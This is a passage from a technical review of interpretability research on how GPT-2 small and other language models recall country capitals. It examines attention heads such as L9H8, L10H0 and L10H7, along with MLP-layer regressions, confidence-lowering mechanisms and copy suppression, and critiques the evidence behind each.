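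Lv and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position after each layer. Neither the country nor the capital stands out until layer 9, where both appear and the country reaches a probability of about 50%. The capital overtakes the country at layer 10. Layer 11 then lowers both probabilities, leaving the capital with an average output probability of only 5.5%. GPT-2 small tends to assign more probability to a safe continuation such as "not".

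The lens easily detects a copy of the country's embedding, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding. But the country may have reached the last position before layer 9 in a different form that the lens misses.

### How the patching score works

To find the responsible heads, Lv and colleagues used path patching from each head at the last token directly to the final vector. In place of the head's output they put its average over a set of altered prompts, which erases the identity of the country. The score is the resulting change in the logit of the right capital. For the France prompt and a head $h$, with the sign chosen so that helpful heads score above zero, it is

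$$\text{effect}(h) = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris} \mid \text{output of } h \text{ replaced})$$

The right capital's logit averages about 13 on these prompts. Suppose it is 13.0 for "Paris" and drops to 11.8 when the experimenter replaces the output of L9H8. The head then has a direct effect of 1.2. If replacing another head raises the logit to 13.5, that head has an effect of −0.5 and works against the answer. (Apart from the mean of 13, these numbers are invented.)

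Such a score can include effects through later MLP layers, so a head with a positive effect may write "France" rather than "Paris". Finding out what a head writes takes a separate test.

### What L9H8 and L10H0 write

L9H8 and L10H0 had the largest positive direct effects. For each head, Lv and colleagues measured the correlation between its attention to the country and the size of its output along the country's unembedding vector. The correlations were 0.77 and 0.90, similar to those of Wang and colleagues' name movers.

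This is unsurprising for L10H0, which is one of the three name movers in the indirect-object circuit and appears to copy a country to the end of the prompt in the same way that it copies "Mary". Elhelo and Geva (2024) found independent support for this copying in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They multiplied the embedding matrix, a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix to see which output tokens the head promotes for each input token. Without running the model on any prompt, they classified all of Wang and colleagues' name movers as heads that copy names.

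The label "mover" still describes only part of what such a head does. A head in GPT-2 small writes a vector that can vary in 64 dimensions, and the correlation covers only one of them. The same output could carry other information about France, including its capital, in directions that don't align with any token's unembedding vector.

L9H8 is not in the indirect-object circuit, and it maps some countries to their capitals, which a copying head should not do. Lv and colleagues found this by passing the countries' bare embeddings through its OV matrix and then through the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues had done in GPT-2 XL. No MLP layer takes part in this calculation, so the link between those countries and their capitals must come from the embeddings and the head's weights. An account in which only MLP layers look up capitals is therefore incomplete for GPT-2 small.

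How much this changes the explanation of recall depends partly on whether L9H8 transforms the country or just copies it. As in Geva and colleagues' test, a head that only copied "France" might also raise "Paris". L10H0 is a natural control because it copies countries too. If its matrix yields as many capitals as L9H8's, the link between country and capital is already in the embeddings. If it yields far fewer, L9H8 has learned something about capitals.

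The other question is whether the head's ability matters on real prompts, where it receives the vector at "France" after nine layers of processing, not the bare embedding. Even with L9H8's contribution, the country is still ahead of the capital at the end of layer 9. The head may begin the shift from country to capital, but most of it happens after layer 9.

### Similar heads in larger models

Models other than GPT-2 small also have heads that map countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva searched for them using a list of country–capital pairs. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they counted a head if the capital was among its ten highest-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the countries. This threshold is low, since a head tested on Lv and colleagues' 15 countries would meet it with only three.

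In GPT-2 XL, setting the outputs of 38 of these heads to zero, out of 1,200 heads, reduced accuracy on capitals from 88% to 0%. In Pythia-12B, accuracy fell from 97% to 0%, whereas removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated control tasks hardly changed (89% before, 90% after). These larger models therefore need such heads to name a capital, but this doesn't settle where the fact comes from, because removing a head that only passes on what an MLP layer wrote at the country's position would lower accuracy just as much.

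Elhelo and Geva also ran prompts that do not ask for a capital, such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the heads whose weights favoured capitals tended to promote the capital even on these prompts, with a correlation of 0.85 between the score from the weights and the score on the prompts. These heads resemble the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues described, which promote words associated with the subject whatever the question is. L9H8 may be another, but Elhelo and Geva's comparison for GPT-2 small covers name copying, not capitals.

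*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), a survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, gives no sign that recalling capitals is the main role of L9H8. It used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and grouped the ten features most closely tied to each head. The survey lists four notable heads in layer 9 and six in layer 10, but not L9H8 or L10H0. It could easily have missed a minor role in recalling capitals, since ten features per head is a small sample. It also found that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, so "the capital head" would be a misleading name for L9H8 even if the finding holds up.

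### Other wordings, products and worked examples

Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with templates in which the country comes first, such as "Don't forget, X's capital is". L9H8 and L10H0 remained important, and the capital again overtook the country at layer 10. But the country's probability at layer 9 fell from about 50% to 5%, and the top token there was "located" for almost every prompt, a sensible continuation (as in "France's capital is located in"). When they put a worked example in front ("Italy's capital is Rome"), the difference between the two wordings disappeared. The new wording seems to make it harder for GPT-2 small to predict what kind of word comes next, without impairing its recall of the fact.

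This test also implies that GPT-2 small can combine the relation and the country at a token after the country. With this word order, "France" comes before the relation, so the vector that the heads pick up there can't have been prepared for a question about capitals, yet the same two heads still contribute.

One such token is "capital", which now comes after the country. L7H8, a head that attends to "capital", became more influential under the new wording, and Lv and colleagues suggest that it helps to represent the task. But L7H8 may do the same job under both wordings, and the increase may come from their patching method. In "the capital of France is", the vector at "capital" cannot contain anything about France, which comes later, so a head that reads only from there would score close to zero however important it was. In "France's capital is", the vector can contain information about France,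 so the method can detect the head's effect. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* associates L7H8 with phrases such as "issue was Y" and "situation is Z", which suggests a general role in sentences that state what something is.

In a second task, the model had to name the developers of 14 products, including the iPhone, Photoshop and the PlayStation, from templates that end in "X is developed by". L10H0 was active again and moved the product's name to the last position, while L9H8 was inactive. Lv and colleagues conclude that L9H8 is specific to the first task and L10H0 is a more general mover.

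The experiment that found this contrast changed both the subjects and the relation, so it doesn't show whether L9H8 responds to questions about capitals, to countries, or to places in general. Prompts such as "The currency of France is" would help separate these possibilities. If L9H8 still moved "France" and favoured "Paris", its output would depend on the country and not on the question.

The account is also incomplete for the product prompts. The developer's name becomes visible at layer 8, before L10H0 has run, so L10H0 may strengthen the answer on this task but cannot be what first makes it available. Information reaches the last position only through attention, so some head in layers 0 to 8 must already have brought the product or the developer there.

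The third set of tests added one or two worked examples before the question, always about other countries. The influential heads stayed mostly the same, but the country and the capital now appeared at layer 8 instead of layer 9. Lv and colleagues attribute this earlier appearance to L8H11, which moves the country to the last position when the prompt contains examples and has more influence when there are more of them. Elhelo and Geva's analysis of the weights supports this role. For 88% of the names they tried, the token that L8H11 promoted most was the name itself.

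L8H6 also gained influence. It attends from the last token to the capital in the worked example, and Lv and colleagues think this signals that the answer should be the name of a capital. But L8H6 is also one of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, where it steers later heads away from a repeated name. With "The capital of Italy is Rome" in the prompt, it might instead keep the model from repeating "Rome". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* found that L8H6 steers attention towards the right name on some indirect-object sentences, which complicates both readings. Nobody has tested which of these effects L8H6 has on capital prompts.

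| Head | Role on capital prompts | Role in the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| L9H8 | moves the country and writes some capitals | none |
| L10H0 | moves the country | name mover |
| L8H11 | moves the country when the prompt has examples | none |
| L8H6 | attends to the capital in the example | S-inhibition head |
| L7H8 | attends to "capital" | none |
| L11H2 | moves the country, mainly in "X's capital is" | backup name mover |

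Two heads with negative effects, L10H7 and L11H10, are the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Counting them, five of the eight heads that Lv and colleagues single out belong to that circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Eight heads chosen at random would include about one or two from the circuit. GPT-2 small seems to handle countries largely with general machinery for copying names, and L9H8 is the most interesting exception.

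Lv and colleagues also found movers in other model families. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the first influential mover is L19H15. Two heads in layers 17 and 18 become stronger when the prompt contains examples, much as L8H11 does in GPT-2 small. In Llama-2-7B, the country appears at layer 19, where L19H8 is one of the movers.

### What the experiment cannot see

The patching begins at the last token and ends at the final vector, so it cannot show whether L9H8 looked up the capital or only forwarded what one of the nine earlier MLP layers wrote at "France". The test on bare embeddings shows that the head can produce some capitals on its own, but not how often it does so on real prompts. Repeating the measurement with the MLP outputs removed at the country's position would address this directly, but Lv and colleagues did not do so.

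It is also unclear why the heads attend to the country. Each head uses its query and key weights to pick out "France" from a prompt of about ten tokens. Lv and colleagues tried to trace what feeds the queries and keys of the mover heads, and found many scattered heads, each with a very small effect. They suspect that several routes contribute together, so that when an experimenter patches one, the others compensate. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their backup heads. Elhelo and Geva's method doesn't help here because it examines only the OV matrices.

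The experiment can't show most of what the word "capital" contributes, because all 225 prompts ask for a capital and the patching removes only the identity of the country. If GPT-2 small has relation heads like those that Chughtai and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, their output would be much the same on every prompt, and they would score near zero. The small number of influential heads may therefore be due as much to the design of the experiment as to the model.

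The heads also do not amount to a circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense. Lv and colleagues do not isolate L9H8, L10H0 and the later MLP layers from the rest of the model, in either the main experiments or the appendices, to see whether these components can still predict the capital. They also do not test for completeness or minimality. They report checking how well their approximation of the MLP outputs reproduces the model's predictions, but this tests the approximation, not the selection of heads.

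No other group appears to have repeated the patching experiment on GPT-2 small. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) maps a circuit for country–capital prompts that include worked examples, but in Gemma-2 2B, a much larger model from another family. The evidence that L10H0 is a mover is solid, because three studies using different methods found that it copies names. The only evidence that L9H8 stores capitals is one study of 15 countries.

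## What the late MLP layers do with the country (2024)

On capital prompts, "France" appears at the last position in layer 9, and "Paris" overtakes it in layer 10. In the second half of *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Lv and colleagues study the MLP layers that process the country after the attention heads have moved it to that position. They conclude that the MLP in layer 9 amplifies what L9H8 writes, that the MLP in layer 10 turns the country into its capital, and that layer 11 makes the model less confident. All three conclusions depend at least partly on the accuracy of the same regression.

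### Modelling an MLP layer as a weighted sum

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small is a nonlinear function with about 4.7 million weights. On a narrow set of prompts, though, its output may be close to a weighted sum of its inputs. Lv and colleagues fitted such a sum for each layer $\ell$, at the last position only:

$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(m^{\ell}) \approx b^{\ell} + \sum_{h=0}^{11} w^{\ell,h}\, a^{\ell,h} + w^{\ell,r}\, x^{\ell}$$

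Here $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $x^{\ell}$ is the running total on entry to the layer, and each $w$ is a single number. The vector $b^{\ell}$ has 768 entries and represents what the layer adds on every prompt. The weights and $b^{\ell}$ are the same for all 225 prompts. A weight of 0.5 means the MLP layer adds another half of the head's output, and a weight of −1 means it cancels that output.

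Suppose a layer had only one head, which writes (2, 0) for France and (0, 2) for Italy, and suppose the MLP output is (−1, 1) for France and (0, 0) for Italy. A weight of −0.5 on the head's output and a constant of (0, 1) fit both cases exactly. The MLP removes half of what the head wrote and adds one unit in the second direction, whichever country the prompt names.

To check the fit, Lv and colleagues replaced each layer's MLP output with its approximation and ran the model again. The KL divergence between the original and modified models' output distributions, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.21. The right capital's final logit averaged 13.08 in one model and 13.15 in the other.

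The divergence is a weak check on capitals, because the model gives the right capital a probability of only about 5.5%. Cutting that probability a hundredfold, and sharing the difference among the other tokens in proportion, would produce a divergence of 0.20. The logits rule out such a drop on average. But neither number shows whether the altered model still prefers "Paris" to "Rome" after "The capital of France is". Checking that would require the logits of the other capitals. There is also no baseline that replaces each MLP output with its plain average, which might have worked nearly as well because the prompts are so alike.

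Lv and colleagues also report an error of 1% to 2% in most layers. They divide the root mean squared error by the length of the MLP output. If the mean is over the 768 coordinates, as is usual in regression software, this compares the error in one coordinate with the length of the whole vector. The true relative error would then be about 28 times larger ($\sqrt{768}$), or 43% in layer 9, 27% in layer 10 and 46% in layer 11. The regression could still capture the main tendencies of a layer, but it would miss much of the layer's output.

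They fitted each layer four times, holding out a different quarter of the prompts each time. Most weights barely changed, though the weight of L10H8 ranged from −0.33 to −1.43. They do not say whether the held-out prompts contained countries that were absent from the fit. A random split would almost certainly have put every country in both parts, and the test would then provide little evidence about new countries.

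### Does layer 9 amplify L9H8?

Ten of the 13 weights in layer 9 are negative. The other three are 0.08 for L9H8, 0.05 for the incoming running total and 0.04 for L9H2. Lv and colleagues conclude from L9H8 having the largest weight that the MLP layer enhances this head's output and so makes the country, and any capitals the head has written, stand out.

The weight is positive in all four fits but too small to support much of a conclusion. If L9H8 alone raised the logit of "Paris" by 1.2, the MLP layer's 8% would add another 0.1. The layer also adds 5% to everything earlier layers wrote, so L9H8's output gains only about 3% relative to the rest of the running total.

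L9H11 has a weight of −0.64, which is far larger in magnitude, so the MLP layer removes almost two thirds of what this head wrote. It also removes about a quarter of the outputs of L9H1 and L9H4. To the extent that L9H8 stands out after layer 9, it does so mostly because the MLP layer weakens the outputs of other heads in that layer. It's unclear whether this weakening helps recall, because the study doesn't report what L9H11 writes on these prompts.

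L10H0, the other main mover of countries, has a weight of about −0.07 in layer 10. The same reasoning that takes 0.08 as evidence that MLP layers enhance the movers would take −0.07 as evidence that they dampen them. Lv and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would set the L9H8 term to zero and measure how far the logit of the capital drops.

### How layer 10 puts the capital ahead

The case for layer 10 is stronger, because the logit lens shows the order of country and capital reversing within that layer.

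| Vector at the last position | Country | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| running total on entry to layer 10 | 46% | 20% |
| sum of the layer's head outputs, alone | 23% | 21% |
| running total after the heads | 54% | 28% |
| MLP output, alone | 0% | 0% |
| running total after the MLP layer | 29% | 32% |

The capital is still behind after the heads and ahead after the MLP layer, so the MLP output must be responsible. Read on its own, however, that output favours neither word. It is almost perpendicular to both unembedding vectors, with a cosine of 0.048 to the country's and 0.034 to the capital's. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.)

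An invented example in three dimensions shows how a vector nearly perpendicular to both words' directions can still change which word has the higher logit. Let the first coordinate be the logit of "France", the second the logit of "Paris", and the third every other direction. Before the MLP layer, the running total is (5, 4, 23), with "France" ahead. The MLP layer adds (−1, 1, 20), whose cosines with the two words' directions are only −0.05 and 0.05. The sum is (4, 5, 43), with "Paris" ahead.

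Lv and colleagues therefore advise caution when applying the logit lens to the output of a single head or MLP layer. They also suggest why such outputs might be common. If the running total already points to $x$ and the target is $y$, the layer only has to add the difference, $y - x$, which need not resemble either $x$ or $y$.

The third coordinate also matters. The final normalisation divides the running total by roughly its length, which grows from 23.9 to 43.5 in the example. After the division, the score of "Paris" falls from 0.168 to 0.115, even though "Paris" now scores higher than "France". Both words' scores drop relative to those of the tokens that the third direction promotes.

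Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. In the layer 10 MLP, the country loses 25 percentage points of probability and the capital gains only 4. The other 21 points go to other tokens, whose combined share rises from 18% to 39%. It is therefore misleading to say that the layer turns the country into its capital.

To test their explanation, Lv and colleagues considered only the part of the MLP output that lies in the plane of the two unembedding vectors. With $M$ as the matrix whose columns are $u_{country}$ and $u_{capital}$, the projection onto that plane is

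$$P = M(M^{T}M)^{-1}M^{T}$$

They compared the projected vector with $u_{capital} - u_{country}$, the direction from the country to the capital. The cosine similarity was 0.361 for the whole MLP output and 0.946 for the constant $b^{10}$. They admit that 0.361 is not especially high and attribute the switch from country to capital to the constant.

The projection onto the plane keeps only about 5% of the length of the MLP output, given the cosines of 0.048 and 0.034.

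The published averages are also hard to reconcile. A projected cosine of 0.361 means that the MLP output favours the capital over the country. With cosines of 0.034 and 0.048, this requires the capital's unembedding vector to be at least 1.4 times as long as the country's. But the cosines for the running total (0.213 and 0.197 before the MLP layer, 0.160 and 0.155 after it), together with the order of the two logits, imply a ratio between 1.03 and 1.08. Lv and colleagues don't explain how they averaged over the 15 pairs, and a few unusual countries could produce the mismatch. The final normalisation could also contribute, because it weights the 768 coordinates unequally.

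### Why the constant cannot choose Paris

A more basic objection follows from Lv and colleagues' equation, though they do not discuss it. The constant $b^{10}$ is the same on every prompt, so it can raise all capitals relative to all countries, but it cannot favour "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. The vector that Merullo and colleagues transplanted between prompts in GPT-2 medium has the same limit.

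In the regression, the MLP layer only rescales the running total and the head outputs, so anything specific to France must come from them. On this account, the layer that supposedly applies the function "capital of" does not look up the capital.

The lens results for GPT-2 small support the idea that the model looks up the capital earlier. Before layer 10, the right capital already has an average probability of 20%. The country has 46%, which leaves 34% for all other tokens, so at most one other capital could be equally likely. The model has therefore largely selected the right city before the MLP layer in layer 10 runs. L9H8, the MLP layers at the position of "France", and earlier MLP layers at the last position may all have contributed to this.

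The regression does not rule out a lookup in layer 10 either. Its formula has only one weight per head and a shared constant, so it has no term for a rule such as "if France, add Paris". If the MLP layer follows such rules, their effects will mostly be in the part of its output that the regression misses, which may be about a quarter of the output's length. An experimenter could subtract the approximation from the true output and check whether the remainder favours "Paris" on French prompts and "Rome" on Italian ones. Lv and colleagues did not report this comparison.

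The paper calls the constant task-aware, meaning it reflects the question. But the prompts all ask for a capital, so the constant would also include anything layer 10 adds after "is" regardless of the question. Refitting the regression on prompts that ask for a currency would show which part of the constant depends on the question.

### How much a high cosine in a plane means

A cosine of 0.946 is weaker evidence of alignment after projection to two dimensions than it would be in the original 768, where two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.1. In a plane, a random direction has about a one in ten chance of falling within 19 degrees of a given direction (a cosine of at least 0.946). The last column below gives this chance for each of the main cosines that Lv and colleagues report between $b$ and the direction from subject to answer.

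| Model and task | Layer | Cosine | Chance for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "the capital of X is" | 10 | 0.946 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small, "X's capital is" | 10 | 0.944 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small, product developers | 8 | 0.635 | 28% |
| GPT-2 medium, capitals | 15 | 0.661 | 27% |
| GPT-2 large, capitals | 27 | 0.821 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 19 | 0.882 | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 22 | 0.772 | 22% |

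The chances apply to a single pair of words. If 0.946 is the mean over 15 pairs, each with its own plane, then one constant works for nearly all of them, and luck is a much less likely explanation. But the directions from countries to their capitals are probably similar, as the success of Merullo and colleagues' vector arithmetic suggests, so the 15 pairs provide less evidence than 15 independent tests would. The second row adds little evidence because it uses the same countries and the same layer.

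Another problem with the values for the larger GPT-2 models is that Lv and colleagues chose the layers partly by their cosines. In GPT-2 medium, the capital first overtakes the country at layer 15, which also has the best alignment of the 24 layers. For any one pair, the best of 24 random directions in a plane would almost certainly beat 0.661. In GPT-2 large, the capital narrowly overtakes the country at layer 22, but Lv and colleagues place the switch at layer 27, where the country's probability drops sharply and the cosine is highest.

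A constant that only suppresses the country can also score well. If the unembedding vectors for the country and capital are perpendicular and equally long, such a constant has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction from country to capital. The values for GPT-2 medium and for the product prompts are lower than that, so they don't show whether the constant retrieves the answer or only suppresses the subject. The value for capitals in GPT-2 small is well above 0.71, which suggests that the constant also raises capitals.

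Lv and colleagues themselves found a case of suppression in OPT-1.3B. On a prompt that asks for the capital of England, the constant of layer 20 aligns much more closely with the direction from "England" to "not" (cosine 0.778) than with the direction from "England" to "London" (cosine 0.1). They regard the gain they describe for "London" as a by-product of the decline of "England", and they warn that MLP layers need separate study for each model, task and sometimes prompt. The same measurement for "not" would be useful in GPT-2 small, where layer 10 more than doubles the share of words that are neither the country nor the capital.

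### The drop to 5.5% in layer 11

The capital's average probability falls from about 33% at the end of layer 10 to 13.41% after the heads of layer 11, and that layer's MLP then reduces it to the final 5.53%. The country's probability falls proportionally more, from about 29% to 2%.

Merullo and colleagues had not noticed this kind of drop. They described a last phase, saturation, in which the answer stays the top-ranked token through the final layer. Lv and colleagues point out that a token can keep its rank while its probability falls, so a method that tracks only ranks will not detect the decline.

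Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to two mechanisms. In the first, they propose, attention heads carry unrelated material to the last position, where it dilutes the capital. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to attend somewhere, and in layer 11 most heads attend mainly to the prompt's first token. At that position, the OV matrices of some heads produce common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, and those of others produce letters and unrelated word fragments. Blocking the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, barely helped the capital, so Lv and colleagues suspected that many heads contribute to the effect.

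The second mechanism is a push by the MLP layer towards an average token. For each token $v$, let $f_v$ be its relative frequency in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The average token is then

$$\bar{u} = \sum_{v} f_v\, u_v$$

In GPT-2 small, the constant $b^{11}$ has a cosine of 0.933 with $\bar{u}$ across all 768 dimensions, which is too high to be due to chance. But a push along $\bar{u}$ does not necessarily lower the probability of "Paris". Unembedding vectors may have a large component in common, and adding to that component raises all logits by similar amounts, which barely changes the probabilities.

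The more relevant test is whether the constant points from the capital towards the average token. After projection onto the plane of $u_{capital}$ and $\bar{u}$, its cosine with $\bar{u} - u_{capital}$ was 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large. (The paper also gives 0.661 for the unrelated comparison in layer 15 of GPT-2 medium, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) The cosine was relatively low in GPT-2 small, though the paper gives no number, so the evidence for this mechanism is weakest in the model that Lv and colleagues studied most closely. They call the hypothesis anecdotal because they lacked the training data to test it outside the GPT-2 family.

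### Undoing the last layer

Lv and colleagues then tried to reverse both mechanisms. They masked the attention in layer 11 so that each position could attend only to itself. This raised the capital's probability after the heads from 13.41% to 31.68%, close to its value before the layer. They also subtracted $b^{11}$ from the final vector. With both changes, the capital's output probability reached 25.93%.

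The paper gives two starting probabilities for that improvement, 5.53% in one passage and 15.51% in another. The lower figure is the unaltered model's output, and the higher one is probably its output with only the attention mask applied. If so, each change accounts for about 10 of the 20 percentage points gained.

This is the best evidence that layer 11 lowers the capital's probability, and the two changes also worked on the product prompts and in OPT-1.3B. They are weaker evidence about the cause. The mask cuts off the country as well as the first token, and makes every head write something based on the last token instead. Subtracting a vector can have an effect just because of the vector's length, even if it doesn't point towards common words.

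The two changes also raise the country's probability from about 2% to 15%. The capital is 2.8 times as likely as the country in the unaltered model, but only 1.8 times as likely with the changes and 1.15 times as likely at the end of layer 10. Layer 11 therefore shifts the balance from country to capital at least as much as layer 10's MLP does, even though it lowers both probabilities. These are ratios of averages, so individual countries may differ. Undoing layer 11 makes the model more confident but worse at separating the capital from the country.

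The low probability doesn't by itself show a failure of recall, because in web text "the capital of France is" may continue with "not" or "a" as well as with "Paris". The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If "Paris" follows half the time and "a" the other half, a model that gives "Paris" 90% and "a" 10% has an average loss of 1.20, while one that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.69. Lv and colleagues explain the drop as protection against such confident errors. They do not compare 5.53% with how often the capital follows such phrases in the training text, so it's unknown whether the last layer corrects overconfidence here or overcorrects.

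A worked example in the prompt makes the decline in the last layer milder, presumably because the example makes a bare name a more likely continuation. Lv and colleagues found a similar contrast between two versions of a larger model. Llama-2-7B assigns the right capital a probability of 29.11%, while the chat version, which its developers trained further to answer users, assigns it 76.60%. In both versions, the last layer's heads promote the right answer and only its MLP layer suppresses it.

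### Other ways to lower confidence

Later work supports the idea that the last layers regulate confidence, but offers a different mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", including six in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly, because they write almost entirely into about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions, to which the unembedding matrix gives almost no weight. This lengthens the final vector, so the normalisation shrinks all the logits.

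Three tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 55%, 33% and 12%. The order stays the same, but the prediction is less confident.

To isolate this effect, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, first with the normalisation free to adjust and then with its scale held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results were similar. For the entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the change in loss. One of them, neuron 2378 of layer 11, slightly raises the loss when the model is right and limits it when the model is confidently wrong. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had earlier linked such neurons to uncertainty, but also reported cases where activating one made the model more certain.

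Entropy neurons could explain part of the drop in layer 11 even if the layer does not promote common words. They could also explain part of the recovery after $b^{11}$ is subtracted, if removing this constant shortens the final vector. Holding the normalisation scale fixed during the subtraction would test this. But entropy neurons cannot explain everything layer 11 does, because shrinking all logits brings the probabilities of capital and country closer together, and in layer 11 they move apart. Something in the layer must also suppress the country specifically. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that neurons that suppress particular tokens are densest in the final layers of every model it examined. Attention heads can contribute too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident.

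The proposed push towards common words has some independent support. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) notes that GPT-2 has no separate bias on its logits in which to store word frequencies, so this information has to come from other parts of the model. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small and in Pythia models that move the output towards or away from the frequencies of words in the training text. But lowering confidence does not always mean favouring common words. In Pythia-410M, one of these neurons lowers confidence by suppressing common words, because the model on average predicts them more often than their frequency warrants.

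Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, offer a better way to measure such a push than the average token. They searched for the one direction $d$ whose logits best match the logarithms of the word frequencies:

$$W_U\, d \approx \log f$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $f$ lists the frequency of each token. The researchers found a good match in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, then measured how strongly each prediction points along $d$. In Llama-3.2-3B, this alignment is stronger when a sentence begins with "In this world" than when it begins with "In the Louvre", which leaves fewer plausible continuations. It weakens as the context grows in coherent text, but stays strong when the researchers shuffle the words.

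Liu and colleagues also ran a control with random directions, which the subtraction of $b^{11}$ lacks. Reducing the component along $d$ improved a small Llama model's results on mathematical word problems, while changes of the same size in random directions made them worse. They did not run these tests on GPT-2. Measuring the component along $d$ before and after the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on Lv and colleagues' 225 prompts, would show whether that layer moves the prediction from "Paris" towards common words.

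## Heads that suppress copying, and whether they recall facts (2023 to 2025)

L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of the right answer in the indirect-object task and on prompts about capitals. But when a prompt contains a false statement, they make the model more likely to give the true answer, which raised the question of whether they take part in factual recall. Evidence from 2025 suggests that they lower the score of a word the model is about to repeat, even when repeating it would be correct, and that they don't supply the fact.

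### How L10H7 suppresses a repeated word

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues aimed to explain what L10H7 does on ordinary web text, not just on one narrow task. Their opening example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers raise the logit of "love" at the last position, a naive copy of a word that has already occurred.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love". Its query and key weights match the word that the running total currently favours with the same word earlier in the text.
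3. The head's OV matrix writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so "war" can come out on top.

McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the weights. Let $\tilde{e}_t$ be the vector for token $t$ after the first MLP layer, and $u_v$ the unembedding vector of token $v$. Leaving normalisation aside, the first expression below is what the head adds to the logit of $v$ if it attends only to $t$. The second measures how strongly the head attends to $t$ when the model is predicting $v$, with $W_{QK}$ standing for the combined query and key weights:

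$$\tilde{e}_t\, W_{OV}\, u_v^{T} \qquad\qquad u_v\, W_{QK}\, \tilde{e}_t^{T}$$

For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 95.7% of tokens, the strongest attention match to a prediction is the predicted token itself.

The second result might arise only because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which would let the head match identical tokens. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used the vectors from after the first MLP layer on both sides of the comparison, and the match became much weaker. The head responds more to what the model is predicting than to the latest input.

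### How much of the head this explains

To measure how complete the account is, McDougall and colleagues removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. From each earlier token they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages. They then compared the damage with that from replacing the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

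$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the unaltered model's predictions on OpenWebText. The share was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of the text where removing the head changed the predictions most.

This result is stronger than those for most heads in the indirect-object circuit because it covers both the head's role and its mechanism on general text. But the test keeps the head's actual attention weights for the tokens that remain, so it does not test what determines the strength of the suppression. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

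L11H10 also suppresses copying, one layer later, and partly compensates when L10H7 is removed. It then suppresses "love" more, because L10H7 has not already weakened that prediction. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in the indirect-object task to the same dependence on the strength of the prediction. Without the name movers, the model predicts the right name less strongly, so the two negative heads lower it less.

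They also tested GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. Of all 144 heads, L10H7 most strongly reduces the model's tendency to continue the repetition. A random sequence is neither true nor false, so this behaviour requires no knowledge of the world. This result predates the proposal that the head helps the model state facts.

### Shifting Pythia-1.4B between memory and context

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied prompts in which the context contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The answer "London" comes from the context and "Warsaw" from memory. They paired each of 248 countries with every other country's capital to produce nearly 63,000 prompts.

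Pythia-1.4B gave the remembered capital in 43% of cases and the false capital given in the context in 26%. It gave the remembered capital more often for countries that appear often in its training text, and was less likely to give the false capital when that capital was a common word in the same text. The GPT-2 models showed the same tendencies, more clearly in the larger sizes, although Yu and colleagues had to use word counts from Pythia's training text.

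They then looked for heads whose output favours one answer over the other, and chose L15H7 as a "memory head". When they multiplied its value vectors by a negative number, 86.2% of answers came from the context and only 4% from memory. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising the share of remembered answers from 43% to 50%.

This does not show whether L15H7 supplies "Warsaw" or lowers "London". Yu and colleagues selected the head by the difference between the two logits, and either effect would score equally well on that measure. If the head lowers "London", reversing its sign would make it promote "London", which would also fit the results.

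They examined the head's weights and found that its main output directions correspond to geographical words. They concluded that the head is specific to geography and doesn't represent truth in general. However, their method, a singular value decomposition of the OV matrix, doesn't determine the sign of each direction, so the list of words doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers their logits.

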